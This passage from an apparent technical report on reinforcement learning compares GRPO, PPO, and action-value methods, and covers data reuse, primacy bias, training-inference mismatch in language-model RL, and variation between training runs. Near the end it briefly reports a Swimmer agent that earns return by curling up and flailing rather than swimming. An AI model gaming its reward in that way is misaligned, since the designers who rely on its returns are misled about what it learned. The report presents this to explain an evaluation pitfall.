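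Wei's results also fit a study of classic control tasks by de Oliveira and colleagues, in which PPO usually beat GRPO with groups of only eight episodes. But larger groups, of up to 64, generally did worse than groups of eight, even after the same number of updates. The researchers suspect this is because their groups mixed episodes with different starting states. This explanation seems incomplete, because averaging over more episodes should still reduce the noise in each update.

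GRPO also failed to learn HalfCheetah without discounting, and did best there with γ = 0.9. HalfCheetah was the only task in which episodes never ended early, so failures were harder to see in the returns. GRPO is better suited to language models because their tasks have clearer outcomes and training starts from a policy that already succeeds sometimes.

### An implicit value signal

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) that training without a critic still uses value information. If every step from the model's parameters to the reward is differentiable, backpropagation computes how a small change in each state would affect the return. On average, this effect equals the gradient of the value function at that state.

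The exact result assumes a differentiable reward and continuous actions, each the sum of a mean and noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameters. Text generation breaks these assumptions, because the model samples discrete tokens and the reward may come from a program that only marks the answer right or wrong. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that attention provides another differentiable path between positions, and that the missing path through the sampled token matters little when entropy is low. But entropy is high where the model is choosing between different continuations, so the approximation is weakest at the tokens where credit assignment could matter most.

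To test the claim, suppose an answer has two tokens and each is right half the time. One reward rule scores only the first token, and another scores only the second. If both tokens are right, the reward is 1 and the expected baseline is 0.5 under either rule, so GRPO makes the same update. But after the first token, the true value is 1 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. Backpropagation through one answer can't recover this difference, because the reward affects the update only through a single number. Averaging over many answers can, but a critic is useful because it reduces the number needed.

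The paper's own experiment doesn't test credit over long answers either. A 1-billion-parameter model had to copy one of four labels, A to D, with the probability of the correct label as the reward. Across pretraining checkpoints, a score based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. The score may help choose a checkpoint for this task, but the task has only one decision, so no earlier tokens need credit. Wei's small-batch results suggest that an implicit signal, if there is one, doesn't fully replace a critic.

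### Action-value methods for language models

Some researchers have tried to do without policy gradients. According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), action-value methods are rare because there are too many possible outputs to evaluate each one. This rules out scoring every complete answer, but not every possible next token, since a language model already outputs a number for each of those.

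One approach leaves the language model unchanged and uses learned action values to steer it. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes, ILQL learns these values from a fixed dataset, while Q♯ learns a distribution of returns. Q♯ divides the action values by the KL penalty's weight, τ, and adds them to the model's logits, which gives the optimal policy under that penalty. Suppose the model assigns two tokens equal probability, their action values are 0.8 and 0.3, and τ is 0.25. The difference in logits becomes 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the first token's probability, relative to the second, rises from 50% to 88%. However, the developer must run a value model while generating text.

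Another approach trains the language model itself with a value-learning loss, using the link between logits and action values from the previous section. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) presents one such method, which can learn from off-policy data and measures the Bellman error over a whole answer instead of token by token. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on this method and notes that it needs one answer per prompt and no critic network. The paper also says the method avoids the "double sampling" problem, in which an unbiased gradient requires two independent samples of the next state. In ordinary text generation, the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so this benefit matters mainly for agents whose tools return unpredictable results.

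*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) learns the values of a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random. If only correct answers earn a reward, a token has a positive value exactly when some continuation leads to a correct answer. An agent that knew these values exactly could succeed by always choosing a token with a positive one. But if only one five-token continuation is correct and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the token's value is 10⁻²⁵, so a practical method has to approximate. The paper reports that storing action values directly in the language model's parameters is unstable, because the targets drift and the values tend to diverge. Training a separate action-value model from scratch would take a lot of compute.

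Action-value methods can remove the critic and reuse old data, but they bring back the instability of bootstrapping or require a second model. They also provide a way to derive a policy, which language models don't need because a pretrained model is already a policy that can be sampled and improved directly. Wei's comparison didn't include these methods, so it is unclear how they would perform under the same conditions.

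### What open models use

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* calls PPO and GRPO the most widely adopted methods for training language models to reason. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known open model trained with GRPO, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from 2025, used a critic. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a more recent open model, describes running generation and updates separately when training on software-engineering, terminal and search tasks, so that slow tasks don't leave hardware idle. The training also limits each token's importance ratio, and both measures work with or without a critic.

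Long agent tasks may make critics more attractive again, because each extra attempt takes a lot of computation. In Wei's terminal experiments, generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time, not counting the work of running the agents' commands. Critic designs are also still changing. *TPPO* (2026) builds the value of a partial answer from successive changes in its log-odds of success. It also lists another recent method that trains PPO's critic with HL-Gauss, the classification loss that helped action-value methods on Atari.

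## Reusing old data and what it costs

An agent is sample-efficient if it needs few environment steps to reach a given score. Sample efficiency does not measure computing time, since a learner that updates its networks 20 times after every step may need little data and still take days to train.

Q-learning can train on the same transition many times because its target doesn't depend on the policy that collected the data. A plain policy gradient needs new samples after each update because it averages over the current policy's own actions. Suppose an agent took action 1 in 80% of its samples, for a reward of 1, and action 2 in 20%, for a reward of 2. After some updates, it takes each action half the time. The true gradient for action 2's logit is now +0.25, but the old samples give 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.2, so training on them would make the better action less likely.

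Multiplying each sample by its importance ratio (0.625 for action 1 and 2.5 for action 2) restores the correct +0.25. PPO relies on this correction to take several passes over each batch, but then discards or heavily devalues the data (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Fewer steps or fewer hours

Training time depends on both the environment and the learner:

time = steps × (time per environment step + updates per step × time per update)

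Suppose an off-policy agent needs a million steps and makes one 5-millisecond update after each, while an on-policy agent needs 20 million steps but its updates average 0.05 milliseconds per step.

| Environment | Average time per step | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 50 ms | 15 hours | 12 days |
| Many parallel simulators | 0.01 ms | 84 minutes | 20 minutes |

The two agents break even at about 0.2 milliseconds per step.

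Results on simulated robots follow this pattern. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) compares a new on-policy method, AA-PDA, with SAC and TD3. SAC had the best normalized score across tasks, 0.904. TD3 scored 0.796 and AA-PDA scored 0.749, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. But AA-PDA trained 13–48 times faster than SAC and 20–27 times faster than TD3 on the same hardware.

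Off-policy methods also take less wall-clock time to train when the simulator is slow. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulating a human runner took up most of the training time. The off-policy methods, TD3 and SAC, converged in about 12 hours, while PPO took 36–48. Their runners covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds, while PPO's covered about 60.

Massive parallelism can reverse that result. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) ran PPO in 2,048 copies of each environment, and PPO often reached high returns in less time than SAC, though it used more steps. SAC ran in its default configuration, so this compares typical setups rather than the algorithms alone. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) adapted SAC to massively parallel simulation of legged robots, where it matched PPO's reward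 but still took longer, partly because it made many more updates per step and needed a learning rate about ten times smaller.

For discrete actions, the closest comparison is the earlier one between PQN and Rainbow on Atari. PQN needed slightly more data to match Rainbow's median score, but only about a fiftieth of the training time. The methods differ in other ways besides Rainbow's large replay buffer, but replay clearly isn't essential when game frames are quick to generate.

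Reuse matters more when data is scarce. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 agent steps per game, which is about two hours of play, or 1/500 of a standard run. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, a version of Rainbow tuned for small datasets scores 0.183. SPR, a later method that builds on Rainbow and makes two updates per step by default, scores 0.380.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) accordingly recommends choosing by whichever is the main constraint, fresh interaction or wall-clock time.

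### Overfitting to early experience

An off-policy learner could in principle save data by making more updates after every step, but too many updates can damage the network. In an extreme test, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) let SAC collect 100 transitions on a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still hadn't recovered.

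A second experiment used a more realistic setting of nine updates per step. SAC performed poorly, so the researchers gave its replay buffer to a newly initialized copy of the same agent. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

The researchers call this overfitting to early data "primacy bias". To counter it, they reinitialize some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They reset only the last layer of SPR every 20,000 steps and all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps. DrQ is a related method that learns from images. The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

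| Method and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k (human = 1) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated control (maximum 1,000) | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control from images (maximum 1,000) | 569 | 762 |

The uncertainty ranges with and without resets overlap for SAC, but not for SPR or DrQ. Resets helped more as the number of updates per step increased. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score, and this was also the setting where SAC with resets scored highest.

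Resets also helped on tasks where value estimates had failed. In one balancing task with rare rewards, DrQ learned nothing even though about 2% of the stored episodes reached the goal. In another task, its estimates diverged despite its twin critics. DrQ with resets learned near-optimal policies in both. It is hard to tell which problem the resets fixed, because a reset removes overfitting, runaway values and any lasting damage to the network at the same time.

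Performance drops after each reset, then usually recovers within a few thousand steps. The drop is tolerable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a robot already in use. Also emptying the replay buffer at each reset badly hurt performance.

### Plasticity loss in PPO

Plasticity loss is a network's declining ability to learn from new data as training goes on. Reusing data speeds up this decline by adding updates, but on-policy agents can also lose plasticity because their data and value targets keep changing too.

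In 2024, Skander Moalla and colleagues found that when PPO was trained on Atari games and simulated robots, its networks' internal features became less varied and the networks got worse at fitting new targets. More passes over each batch made this worse, and eventually the actor's performance collapsed, whether or not the critic was still accurate. Clipping didn't prevent the collapse. Once a network represents many states in nearly the same way, an update for one state also changes the policy in the others.

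In the same year, Arthur Juliani and Jordan Ash found that plasticity loss was widespread in on-policy agents when the environment changed during training. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some were worse than doing nothing. Methods that continually regenerate parts of the network consistently helped.

### Predicting the trade between data and computing

If more updates save data but eventually cause harm, a developer needs to know how many to make. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, fitted a formula for the data needed to reach a given score with σ updates per environment step:

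data = D_min · [1 + (σ/σ₀)^(−a)]

D_min is the least data the agent would need, no matter how many updates it made. It ranged from 24,000 steps for balancing a pole to 380,000 for a humanoid learning to stand. The fit gave σ₀ = 0.45 and a = 0.74 on the DeepMind Control tasks, and σ₀ = 4.02 and a = 0.69 on four OpenAI Gym tasks. The researchers call their methods value-based, but this report classes SAC and the others they tested as actor-critic.

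The best batch size shrank as σ rose, because large batches repeated the same data more often and increased overfitting. Together, the two fits predict the effect of going from one update per step to eight.

| | DeepMind Control | OpenAI Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 28% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Number of updates | 5.8 times as many | 3.6 times as many |
| Total computation | 2.2 times as much | 1.8 times as much |

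Total computation grows less than the number of updates because each update uses a smaller batch. But updates must run one after another, so the time spent on them may grow by nearly the factor in the middle row.

Rybkin and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI Gym by leaving out the two lowest or the two highest update ratios and predicting their results from the rest. They also fitted rules for batch size and learning rate on ratios from 1 to 8 and applied them at 0.5 and 16. Finally, they predicted the best ratio for the two largest combined budgets of data and computation. They report that all these predictions held up well. On DeepMind Control, the best ratio fell by a factor of about 3.4 for every tenfold increase in the budget.

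This is good evidence that training is predictable within a moderate range, but doubling the highest ratio is a short extrapolation, and the largest networks had about five million parameters. Before fitting, the researchers replaced each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls, so the formula predicts when an agent first reaches a score, not whether its performance later collapses.

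Network size changes how much reuse is safe. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger batches always reduced TD error on training data but made small networks worse on held-out transitions. Larger networks could use larger batches before this happened.

To find the cause, they trained a second critic only to fit the main critic's targets. When the main critic was small, even a much larger second critic predicted held-out targets poorly. The poor targets therefore seem to matter more than a lack of capacity to fit them. A developer with spare hardware may do better to enlarge the network than to add updates, since a GPU can do much of a larger network's extra work in parallel.

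### Importance ratios over long answers

A policy-gradient learner can correct for old data with importance ratios, but the ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for its actions. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.01, the answer's ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If every token has a ratio of 0.99, the answer's ratio is about 0.00004.

A few answers can therefore outweigh all the others in a batch. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. For answers of T tokens, if the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of s, the effective sample size is roughly exp(−Ts²) times the batch size. For 1,000 tokens, that is 90% of the batch when s = 0.01, 8% when s = 0.05 and 0.005% when s = 0.1.

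Most language-model training avoids the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for the old policy's choice of each token but not for its choice of the text before that token. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the uncorrected gradient. The bound grows with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises it ninefold.

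### How fresh data becomes off-policy

Even freshly generated answers can be off-policy. Developers usually generate them with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two programs load the same parameters but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

One cause is rounding. The two programs add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounded result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4 gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 101. Small differences like this build up through the network's layers. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traced one sentence through Qwen3-8B. Most token probabilities were nearly identical in the two programs, but at one position they gave the highest probability to different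 tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because they send each token through a few subnetworks, or experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding explained the many small discrepancies in such models, while differences in which experts were chosen were a major cause of the rare large ones.

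Stale parameters are another source of mismatch. To avoid idle hardware, many systems keep generating answers with an older copy of the model while the trainer updates the current one. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates this effect from the difference between the generating and training programs by also computing each token's probability with the trainer's program and the older parameters. In the paper's runs, the gap between the two programs stayed roughly constant, while the gap from stale parameters grew with every update and was widened further by the biased updates it caused.

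### Whether mismatch causes collapse

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives the cleanest evidence that training can fail when the generation program's probabilities differ from the trainer's. It introduces VeXact, a generation program that matches the trainer's probabilities exactly, and compares it with vLLM when training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths with REINFORCE. With vLLM, the reward on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.534.

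GRPO showed the same pattern on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it eventually fell to nearly zero if the trainer recomputed the old probabilities for the importance ratio, and to about 0.4 if the trainer used the ones vLLM computed. Training with VeXact was also stable with other random seeds.

Zhang and colleagues disagree that numerical error is the root cause. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, accuracy collapsed at around step 300, as the mismatch surged. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low for far longer, although the two programs had not changed. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the model into regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects.

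Their solution is to lower the learning rate during training. Average answer length roughly tripled around step 100, well before the collapse, and they use this jump to decide when to start lowering the rate. They then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This stabilized both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter model and raised their best accuracy.

These findings are compatible. The VeXact runs show that removing the mismatch can prevent collapse without lowering the learning rate, and Zhang's runs show that smaller updates can prevent it even when the mismatch remains. Collapse may need both a biased gradient and updates large enough to amplify the bias. Repeating Zhang's experiment with matching probabilities would show whether noisy updates alone can cause collapse.

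Zhang's growing mismatch is harder to reconcile with the constant numerical gap in Li's experiments. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps and deliberately studied models that hadn't collapsed, so they may have stopped too early to see growth. Zhang's measure also adds up the differences over a whole answer, so it tends to rise as answers get longer, even if the error per token stays the same.

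### Which corrections work

In the two-action example from the start of this section, the uncorrected old samples gave a gradient of −0.2 instead of +0.25. Truncated importance sampling, which here caps the importance ratios at 2, gives +0.15. Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in 2026, takes each sample's ∇log π and subtracts the average of ∇log π over the actions of the policy that generated the data. It uses no importance ratios and gives +0.16. Both corrections recover the right direction here but make the gradient too small.

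Li and colleagues compared them by training Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles. In one setting, the generation program stored the model at low precision, and in the other, it kept the initial parameters for all 40 training steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on test puzzles. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

| Correction | Low-precision generation | Stale parameters |
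|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Both corrections nearly eliminate the damage from low precision, but no method in the table gets close to on-policy accuracy with stale parameters. Clipping's failure in the last column depends on how Li's PPO measured its ratios. It measured them from the trainer's policy just before each batch, so it never limited the total distance from the policy that generated the answers. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO can train on stale data, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this choice of reference.

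Li's own method combines centering with a clip measured from the older parameters. It also copies the current parameters to the generation program when the effective sample size falls below half. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was no more accurate than the last row of the table (31.7% against 32.0%). On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the copying prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent. The copying is more a rule for when to stop using stale data than a correction for it, and each copy gives up some of the time that stale generation saves.

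The VeXact researchers corrected for numerical mismatch by capping token ratios and rejecting whole answers with too much total mismatch, which brought them close to their exact reference. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the importance-sampling corrections they tried only delayed the collapse, and that only a cap on token ratios prevented it. They also report that higher numerical precision wasn't enough, whereas Penghui Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that a more precise 16-bit number format made training more stable.

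The right cap may depend on the token. With a fixed cap of 2, a token that the trainer gives a probability of 50% reaches the cap when the two programs' odds differ by a factor of 3. At 99%, the odds have to differ by a factor of 101. Yu and colleagues found that disagreements in odds are about equally common at every confidence level, so they use a cap that tightens as the probability rises:

cap = 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token

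With λ = 1, the cap is 1.5 for a token with 50% probability and 1.01 for one with 99%. Of the methods tested, this one had the highest average maths accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models. However, the cap is so close to 1 for tokens with very high probability that it is sensitive to rounding in the stored probabilities. Without a lower limit on 1 − p, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

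Developers often monitor the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, but it can miss this kind of failure. In the GRPO runs with recomputed probabilities, it stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Li and colleagues also saw collapses that didn't show up in a KL divergence measured on text from the older model. Regularly testing the current model's answers is a safer check.

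## How much results differ between training runs

Two training runs with the same code, settings and task can produce very different agents. The runs usually differ in their random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial parameters, the agent's exploratory actions, the order of the training data and often chance events in the environment. Small early differences can grow because each agent collects its own data. In the two-step task, an agent that happens to go right in B early on will probably keep returning there, while another may settle on "stop". Noise in single gradient estimates also makes runs differ.

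### Ten runs of one algorithm

Much of the discussion began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson, Islam and colleagues. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), and the gap could easily have been mistaken for a difference between two algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

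The experiment shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of these the groups will differ a lot by chance. Successive points on a learning curve aren't independent either, so the p-value may be too small.

Henderson and colleagues also compared TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, another actor-critic method that limits policy changes. The table gives average returns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

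| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |

DDPG has the highest average score of the four methods on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the other two robots, which fall over more easily. All four methods are actor-critic by this report's definition, so knowing that a method is actor-critic isn't enough to predict its score or how much that score varies between training runs.

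### Measuring reliability

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues measured variation within a training run, between runs, and between repeated trials of the same trained policy. For each, they calculated both the width of the middle half of the results and the average of the worst results. Suppose 18 of 20 runs score between 900 and 950 and the other two score 0. The middle half is less than 50 points wide, so the algorithm looks reliable by that measure, but the worst tenth of the runs average 0.

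They trained REINFORCE, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns during training and REINFORCE the worst. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. After training, however, both were relatively unreliable when the same policy was run repeatedly. The researchers also analysed five runs each of DQN and three of its descendants on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, which learns a distribution of returns, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures.

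This ranking can't show whether reliability depends on the family of methods, because Chan's team tested the action-value methods only on Atari games and the others only on robot control. The ranks also don't show how large the differences were, and the order varied somewhat between tasks. The team tuned the settings separately for each robot task, so a developer who uses default settings may see a different order.

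Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran a larger study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the task's score range. The gap never exceeded 5% in their supervised-learning experiments but was often much larger in reinforcement learning, and it was larger for PPO than for SAC. Normalizing the network's activations narrowed the gap for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC. DQN and Rainbow varied about equally on five Atari games.

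PPO trained for ten times as many steps as SAC, so the comparison isn't quite equal, but it suggests that two actor-critic methods can differ clearly in reliability. Neither Chan's team nor Tanaka and Mahmood tested action-value methods on the same tasks as actor-critic ones, so any effect of a method's family on reliability remains unmeasured.

On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed. A developer who trained five agents would see no failures 17% of the time. The usual summary statistics can also hide these failures. If successful runs scored 800 and failed ones 0, the average would be 560 and the standard deviation 367. The range within one standard deviation of the average, 193 to 927, would exclude every failed run. A confidence interval would be narrower and would keep shrinking with more runs, because it measures uncertainty about the average, not how much the next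 run might differ from it.

### Implementation details

Differences between algorithms can also come from code that the algorithm's description barely mentions. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine such details in a standard implementation of PPO. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, lowering the learning rate during training and initializing the networks in a special way all clearly affected the results in the team's tests.

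The researchers then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average return in the table.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

In the comparison made by earlier work, standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 18% on Walker2d, 23% on Hopper and 38% on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the details, PPO's lead shrinks to 8% on Walker2d and 2% on Hopper, and TRPO is ahead on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm doesn't seem to matter much once the details are the same. That conclusion is too strong for Humanoid, where the confidence intervals are far apart, although TRPO's details were tuned for each task and PPO's were not.

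Clipping, PPO's best-known feature, was also less important than expected. A version of PPO with tuned details but no clipping scored higher on all three robots than one with clipping but without those details. On Humanoid, the largest measured importance ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit.

This experiment compares two algorithms from the same family, TRPO and PPO, but it also weakens most claims about the different families, because published comparisons between, say, an action-value method and an actor-critic method usually involve different code. Even one algorithm's results can vary greatly between codebases. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

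### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose algorithm A has a true average score of 100, B has 105, and single runs of either vary with a standard deviation of 20. With three runs each, A has the higher average 38% of the time. This falls to 29% with ten runs each and 4% with 100.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much results differ between training runs on the Atari 100k benchmark. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples from the results to see what a typical paper might have reported. Published scores had ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. Even with 100 runs, the median scores of two identical experiments could differ by 20%.

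Results also depended on the scoring rule. Some papers had reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one. DER scored far above the published result of an algorithm called CURL when both were scored by CURL's rule, although CURL had seemed better.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend an interval instead of a single number. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, works as follows:

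1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement, so some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the overall score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the overall scores.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, as the overall score. If eight runs score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 13, the ordinary mean is 2, mostly because of one run, while the interquartile mean is 0.5. The median is also 0.5 here, but it needs more runs to give a stable result. The paper also recommends a performance profile, a curve showing the fraction of runs that exceed each possible score.

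When the team applied these tools to published results, many of the reported improvements became doubtful. On six control tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above those they were supposed to improve on. On a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a set of 16 games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating the earlier algorithm it was said to improve on.

The bootstrap worked well with ten runs but gave overly narrow intervals with three. The interquartile mean is a poor guide to safety, because a quarter of the runs could fail completely and lower it no more than mildly bad results would. The performance profile shows those failures.

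### Hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting the developer chooses, such as the learning rate or the network's size. In Henderson's tests, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Settings that work for one task may also fail on a similar one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a PPO agent whose settings worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking but not for parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training.

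*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) examined this on a much larger scale and included the offline methods BCQ and CQL. Most methods were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters. On 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every method. On 57 continuous-control environments, the most important hyperparameters often changed from one environment to the next, so tuning only the learning rate isn't enough. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that HalfCheetah was very sensitive to hyperparameter settings, while balancing a pendulum worked across most of the range.

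### Variation in language-model training

Average accuracy seems to vary much less between runs when the agent is a language model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs each of GRPO and the critic-based VC-PPO. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, GRPO scored 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%, and VC-PPO 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%. The standard deviation is about 0.4 points for both, so there is no sign that the critic affected repeatability, although three runs give only a rough estimate. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's standard deviation was also just under half a point, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

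The spread is probably small partly because all runs start from the same pretrained model, whereas a robot's policy usually starts from random parameters. Averaging over benchmarks also reduces the spread. On AIME 2024 alone, the three GRPO runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

*What Broke & Why* gives a much higher figure, about five points between seeds. The required number of runs grows with the square of this figure. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, with a standard deviation of σ between seeds, a developer needs about

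runs per method = 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is five points, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain takes 44, and a two-point gain takes 99. If σ is half a point, 16 runs per method would be enough to detect a half-point gain. Developers therefore have to measure σ for their own model and task to know how many runs they need.

Even small differences between training runs can reverse a comparison between similar methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. In the main experiment, the modified version solved 8.6% of AIME problems on a single attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With two other seeds, the modified version scored slightly lower than GRPO (8.3% against 8.4%, and 8.2% against 8.7%). Its advantage with 256 attempts per problem is more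 credible because it held for all three seeds, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two training runs can produce agents that earn the same return but act differently. If a state has two actions, each worth 0.95, one agent may always take the first and the other always the second. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in behavior by taking pairs of independently trained policies and averaging the divergence between their action probabilities over the states that such policies visit.

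Hussing and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the differences between runs for agents that use Boltzmann exploration. When the temperature τ is low, small errors in Q cause large differences in these agents' behaviour. Suppose one run estimates the values of two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another at 0.9 and 1.0. With τ = 0.01, each agent takes its favourite action more than 99.99% of the time, and the KL divergence between them is about 10. With τ = 1, each takes it 52% of the time, and the divergence is 0.005. They prove that if τ is at least Δ/κ, where Δ is the largest difference between the two runs' action values and κ is a constant, the divergence can't exceed 2κ.

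A single run has no access to another run's action values, so QED sets the temperature from the disagreement between the agent's own twin critics instead. The temperature is high where the critics disagree and falls as they converge. On 18 control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of about 100, with similar returns but somewhat slower learning. The variance of the returns fell by only about half, which suggests that much of the difference in behaviour had little effect on returns. Part of the improvement might come from making every policy more random, since two random policies are always similar. But on a running task the robots' movements also became visibly more alike, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

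An agent can also earn a return through behaviour that its designer would reject, and the return alone doesn't reveal this. In Henderson's tests on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The average returns were 214 for TRPO and 107 for PPO, and the learning curves alone did not show which agents had learned to swim.

Across three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter language model in *QLPO* (2026), accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the average answer length was 9,256 with a standard deviation of 1,076. Relative to their averages, length varied about 16 times as much as accuracy.

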